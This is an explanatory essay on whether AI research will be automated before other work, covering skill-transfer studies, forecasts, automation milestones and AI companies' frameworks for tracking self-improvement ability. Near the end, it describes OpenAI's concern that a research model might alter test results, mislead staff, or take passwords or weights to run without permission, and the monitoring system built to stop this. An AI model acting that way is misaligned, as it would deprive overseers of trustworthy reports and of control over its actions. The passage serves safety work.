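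The detailed results reduce the disagreement between the two studies. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, scores rose from 11 to 65 per cent on a planning test but only from 38 to 40 per cent on a medical exam. Practice at mathematics seems to teach a model to work through a problem, which helps with planning and programming, but it doesn't teach medical facts.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared practice at mathematics with practice at conversation, using 5,000 prompts for each. A computer checked the mathematics answers. A separate model, trained on human preferences, scored the conversations. The results for a model with 4 billion parameters, in per cent, were:

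| Practice | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Practice at mathematics improved conversation only about half as much as practice at conversation did. Practice at conversation, however, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as practice at mathematics did.

Training a model on office work can also teach it skills that help with programming. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a much larger model on 363 long tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on a hard software-engineering benchmark rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. It also ran formal tests of its code in 73 per cent of attempts, up from 38 per cent. The team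 works for Surge AI, which sells training data, and did only one full training run.

Hu and colleagues similarly found that training on knowledge-based problems improved performance in mathematics but not in other knowledge-based work. These results suggest that broad training may help an AI researcher more than research training helps an AI do other jobs. If so, a narrow research system would be less likely to gain other skills as a by-product. But most of the models were far smaller than today's best, and none were trained on AI research itself.

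Practising how to learn may help AI models with a wider range of tasks than practising how to solve problems. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that practised mathematical proofs while learning to find and use the material they needed. Their scores rose by 4.5 percentage points on reasoning with specialist knowledge in other fields. Models that practised with fixed material did worse than the original model on a test of searching for information. These results offer some support for Forethought's view that learning skills transfer well to other fields. However, all the trained models got worse at following set procedures, which many jobs require.

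These experiments do not test whether gains could also spread through a research system finding a better training method. The main evidence that they could is the history of methods such as the transformer, but people discovered those.

### Uneven progress across fields

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics and bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry, while messier fields progressed slowly. Today's models already show a similar gap. Stanford's AI Index concluded in 2026 that leading models match or beat people at competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions (cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). But models that get nearly all multiple-choice science questions right still struggle to carry out laboratory procedures, according to *MetaRSI / RSI2*. These are general models, so the gap does not show how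 far skill at AI research alone would carry over to other fields.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), leading models were right only 46 to 52 per cent of the time about whether a proposed scientific advance would happen, which is close to chance in every field tested. They were not consistently better at forecasting AI research than research in other fields. They predicted the timing of advances much better in AI than in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine, but they were better at recognising which technical approach would work in biology than in AI.

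Benchmark scores suggest AI abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how 17 tests rank AI models. The median correlation is 0.79 between tests of the same kind of ability and 0.68 between tests of different kinds, where 1 means identical rankings. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single general factor accounts for about half the variation in scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown at broadly similar rates across nine areas.

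These correlations would appear even if no skill carried over from one field to another, because developers train each new model on many subjects at once. Similarly, a student who takes both chemistry and French will improve in both, even though studying one doesn't teach the other. A company that trained its models only on AI research might see much weaker correlations.

Forecasters are also divided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts expect general-purpose AI to improve in many specialised fields by 2028–2030 but disagree about how much and how soon. In a note on their paper, two members of Cunningham's team at METR list reasons an acceleration in AI's capabilities might not last, including that some abilities help only with research. They don't find the evidence for this overwhelming.

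### What lopsided progress would mean for society

Chan and colleagues think AI might become superhuman in narrow fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Even an AI that was superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much at first, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

Some fields would get more of the extra time than others. In computer security, AI could speed up both attacks and repairs, although companies may still be slow to install the repairs. Delays are more dangerous in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Chan and colleagues also worry that models with dangerous biological skills could arrive before adequate safeguards against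 misuse.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They warn that a small technical lead could turn into a large gap in power between companies or countries. A government might have years to prepare for AI that can manage a hospital, but only months to prepare for a rival's advantage in hacking. Laws and regulators could fall behind in that one field even if most workplaces had barely changed.

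Reed draws a different lesson for policy. If AI has to learn most jobs by doing them, he thinks governments may be paying too much attention to what happens inside AI companies. Hospitals, manufacturers and armies would hold data that the companies need, so they would have more bargaining power than they realise. They could use it to influence how quickly and on what terms AI enters their fields.

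That bargaining power might not last. Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use. Progress could then quickly spread to other kinds of work. So slow change in hospitals and offices would be poor evidence that they had years to adapt, because the method that ended the delay could come from research few people outside the company had seen.

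## Is AI research likely to be automated before most other work?

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will take over many ordinary jobs before it speeds up AI research. If it does, hospitals and offices would have more warning of the speed-up. AI research will probably be automated before nursing, plumbing and other physical work, because it needs no robots. Whether it will be automated before simpler office work, such as bookkeeping or customer support, is less clear. If AI masters most office work first, it will already be broadly capable when it can do the research, so a narrow research system will never have been an option.

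### Why research might come first

Chan and colleagues think AI may well take over AI research before most other work. Researchers do most of their work on computers, and many of their results have clear scores. A company that automated this work would gain a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also understand their own work better than anyone else does and have better data on it.

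A model can learn a job from examples of people doing it. An AI company has to get examples of insurance claims work from an insurer, but it can collect examples of research by recording what its own staff type. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) lists research tasks that suit this kind of training, such as checking code for bugs, fixing small faults in experiments and flagging training runs that look wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can easily produce many examples with known answers. Choosing good ideas is harder to teach, because researchers may learn only much later whether an idea was good.

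According to the same essay, every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research and has little reason to automate anything else yet, except to earn or raise money. This would explain why nearly all the competent agents of 2025 were coding agents. Researchers would see AI take over their work gradually, while teachers and novelists would notice much less until the companies had finished automating research and turned to other jobs. For a year or two, public models might be far worse at those jobs than they could be with the right training.

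High pay is another reason to expect AI research to be automated early. Suppose an AI worker costs $200,000 a year to run. A company would save money by using it to replace a researcher who earns $1 million, but not a clerk who earns $50,000. If the first capable AI workers are expensive, companies will use them where human labour costs most.

AI research also tolerates mistakes. A laboratory with enough chips can discard its failed experiments and keep the few that work, which a surgeon or an accountant cannot do. An AI that is occasionally brilliant but unreliable might therefore be useful in research before it is safe to use elsewhere. And few laws require a qualified person to do AI research, whereas many require one to prescribe medicine or approve a building.

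### Why other work might come first

Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the main argument that AI research will be automated after most other work. Epoch AI argues that abstract reasoning, which AI is good at, makes up less than half of a scientist's job. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, it judged that only six could be done by reasoning alone, such as writing articles and applying for grants. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials.

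Epoch AI also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need reasoning alone, complex computer use or physical presence. Much of the work required more than reasoning. To do all of it, an AI would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with human teams, manage long projects and handle equipment. Epoch AI argues that an AI with these skills could already do many routine jobs, and so expects AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it automates research.

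Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, which involves no toxic materials or tissue samples. Coordinating with people also matters less if most other researchers are AIs. But managing long projects is as important in AI research as in medicine, and AI was still bad at it in the August 2026 shadow evaluations. Many simpler jobs don't need this skill. A customer-support conversation, for example, may last ten minutes, and the next one doesn't depend on it. Epoch AI's argument is therefore fairly strong when AI research is compared with short, repetitive office tasks, but weak when it is compared with physical work.

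### Where the money is

Epoch AI also argues that automating ordinary work is worth more than automating research. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI attributes about a fifth of this growth (0.4 percentage points) to research and development. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company that does research captures only part of the benefit, because others can use the results. Epoch AI concludes that, for the foreseeable future, AI companies will make more money by automating ordinary office tasks than by building systems that do brilliant research.

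This is a good argument about where most of AI's economic value will come from, but it doesn't show which work AI will take over first. AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so replacing them would barely affect national statistics. The company that replaced them would still benefit directly because it would have better models to sell. A government might also care more about AI research, chip design and weapons than about total output, because those fields affect its power relative to rivals.

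Epoch AI accepts that AI research could be a special case if automated researchers kept improving themselves on a fixed supply of chips, but thinks this unlikely because it expects experiments to run short of compute. It cites an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the elasticity in AI research were similar, Epoch AI calculates that the feedback loop would stop before efficiency had risen tenfold. That would weaken the incentive to automate research first, although a company might still want a tenfold gain very much.

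AI may also take over jobs in a different order from the one in which it becomes able to do them. An insurer that wants to use a new model has to buy it, connect it to old software and satisfy regulators. An AI company can use the same model in its own research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues point out. So AI might become able to handle insurance claims a year before it can do AI research, yet take over the research first.

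### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

People also disagree about when automation will happen because they mean different things by "automated". The blog Planned Obsolescence proposes judging how automated a field is by how far its output would fall if every human stopped working in it and only the machines carried on.

Farm yields might drop by more than 90 per cent without tractors and harvesters, but they would fall to zero without people, because the machines cannot run a farm alone. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines make each other more productive.

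The blog uses the test to define three milestones:

- A field reaches adequacy when machines alone can make some progress, however slow.
- It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed progress up, as in chess, where a human partner can no longer help a computer.

The blogger had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research with the same kind of test. A leading company reaches it when firing all its technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 per cent, which puts full automation somewhat beyond parity. The numbers below are invented to show how the milestones relate, with 100 as the rate of progress when people and AIs work together.

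| Milestone | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Full automation | 80 | 5 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 2 |

A company could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand over a research programme to AIs that could only just keep it going. When the post appeared, its author thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because teams of agents working alone would get badly stuck and stop making progress within weeks. But the author would not have been completely shocked to learn that it already had.

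The post expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The last step is short because parity would give the company the equivalent of millions of researchers. The post expects the same milestones to come later for AI production, which covers chips, factories and power plants. The AIs this research produced would first learn to master robots, mining and manufacturing, using far less data than today's models need. These are one person's guesses, and the author warns that a different definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple a short forecast.

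A survey at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 gives a rough idea of how far its research is from parity. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. Taken literally, the second answer means that losing the agents would hurt about as much as losing 40 per cent of the team. At parity, it would hurt more than losing the whole team. These answers are opinions, and researchers have misjudged the value of AI tools before.

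### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, defines its milestones by skill. The first is a superhuman coder, which can do the work of a leading company's best engineer, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. The last is a general superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at almost all mental work. In the scenario, each system speeds up the research that produces the next.

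AI 2027 puts the automation of AI research ahead of most other work, because its superhuman coder and superhuman researcher need no skills outside AI development. The AIs in the scenario are general models that their developer uses mainly for research, so it does not predict a narrow system. It placed the superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model that predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the team now expected AI to help less before that point. The revision predates the AI models released in 2026.

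### Forecasts

AI researchers used to expect their own job to last longer than most. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, they predicted that machines would take over truck driving, retail sales and surgery well before AI research.

In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked about speed instead of jobs. AI experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. A company could automate its research without reaching that speed if it ran short of chips for experiments. It could also reach that speed while people still did some of the work. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026. That makes a threefold speed-up look less remote than it did in 2025, though the estimate covers one company and mainly well-specified tasks.

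Forecasts from people in the industry tend to be bolder. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Clark also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which cites tentative extrapolations of recent trends. If those trends continue, by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take people months.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced it together with the September 2026 goal for the research intern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI still expects humans to supervise it, so meeting the target would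 not mean that the company no longer needed researchers.

| Forecast | Method | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, experts | Survey, 2025 | AI progress three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| METR pilot, superforecasters | Survey, 2025 | AI progress three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| *AI 2027* | Scenario, 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| OpenAI | Company target, 2025 | More advanced AI researcher | March 2028 |
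| Chan and colleagues | Trend extrapolation, 2026 | Months-long research projects | Mid-2028 |
| Jack Clark | Personal judgement | Automated AI research by the end of 2028 | 60% |

Several of these dates fall in 2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are for different events and the forecasters probably read the same studies and watched the same models improve. OpenAI also chose its own target and decides whether it has met it. It judged that it reached the intern goal on time, yet by October its agents, working alone, completed only 35 per cent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure was 13 per cent in March, and a forecaster who extrapolates the rise will predict an earlier date than one who gives more weight to the tasks the agents still fail.

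### How companies track research ability

AI companies' safety policies treat skill at AI research as a danger even in a model that is unremarkable at other work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, now rates each model separately for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement (the ability to help build better AI).

In the framework's April 2025 version, a model reached the High threshold for self-improvement if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold required either a superhuman research agent or improvements the size of a new model generation in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

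Anthropic and Google DeepMind set different thresholds for AI research capability, none of which requires a model to be good at anything else. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model crossed the first threshold when it could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A later threshold required a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one threshold for a substantial acceleration of AI development and another for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

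No model in the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI released earlier in 2026, reached High for self-improvement. The first publicly released model to do so was GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses self-improvement, hacking and biology in separate sections. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol matches Astra's ratings for cybersecurity (Critical) and for biology and chemistry (High), but falls short of High for self-improvement.

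The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the company's five tests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget |
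| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model from competition data and make accurate predictions |

Mowshowitz calls Astra's improvement on NanoGPT a huge jump. He doesn't think the five tests give a great picture alone, but considers them good enough when combined with the staff's experience of using the model. In all five, the model works on a problem with an answer that OpenAI can check. The model never has to decide which problem is worth solving, so a High rating is better evidence of engineering skill than of research judgement.

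OpenAI worries that such a model could cause harm during research in two ways. It might corrupt the work that later decisions rely on, for example by altering test results or misleading staff about an experiment. Or it might obtain passwords or model weights and run without permission. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), before using Astra more widely inside the company, OpenAI studied its behaviour, isolated the company's research systems better and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

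Comparing Astra and Sol is also a small test of whether research skill can differ between models of similar general ability. Mowshowitz notes that they score almost the same on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, though they differ substantially on several other tests. That fits the idea that a company can raise research skill without raising everything else equally. But even a small difference can put two models on opposite sides of a threshold and give them different ratings. Both models are also broadly capable, so comparing them cannot show how well a model would do AI research if it could do little else.
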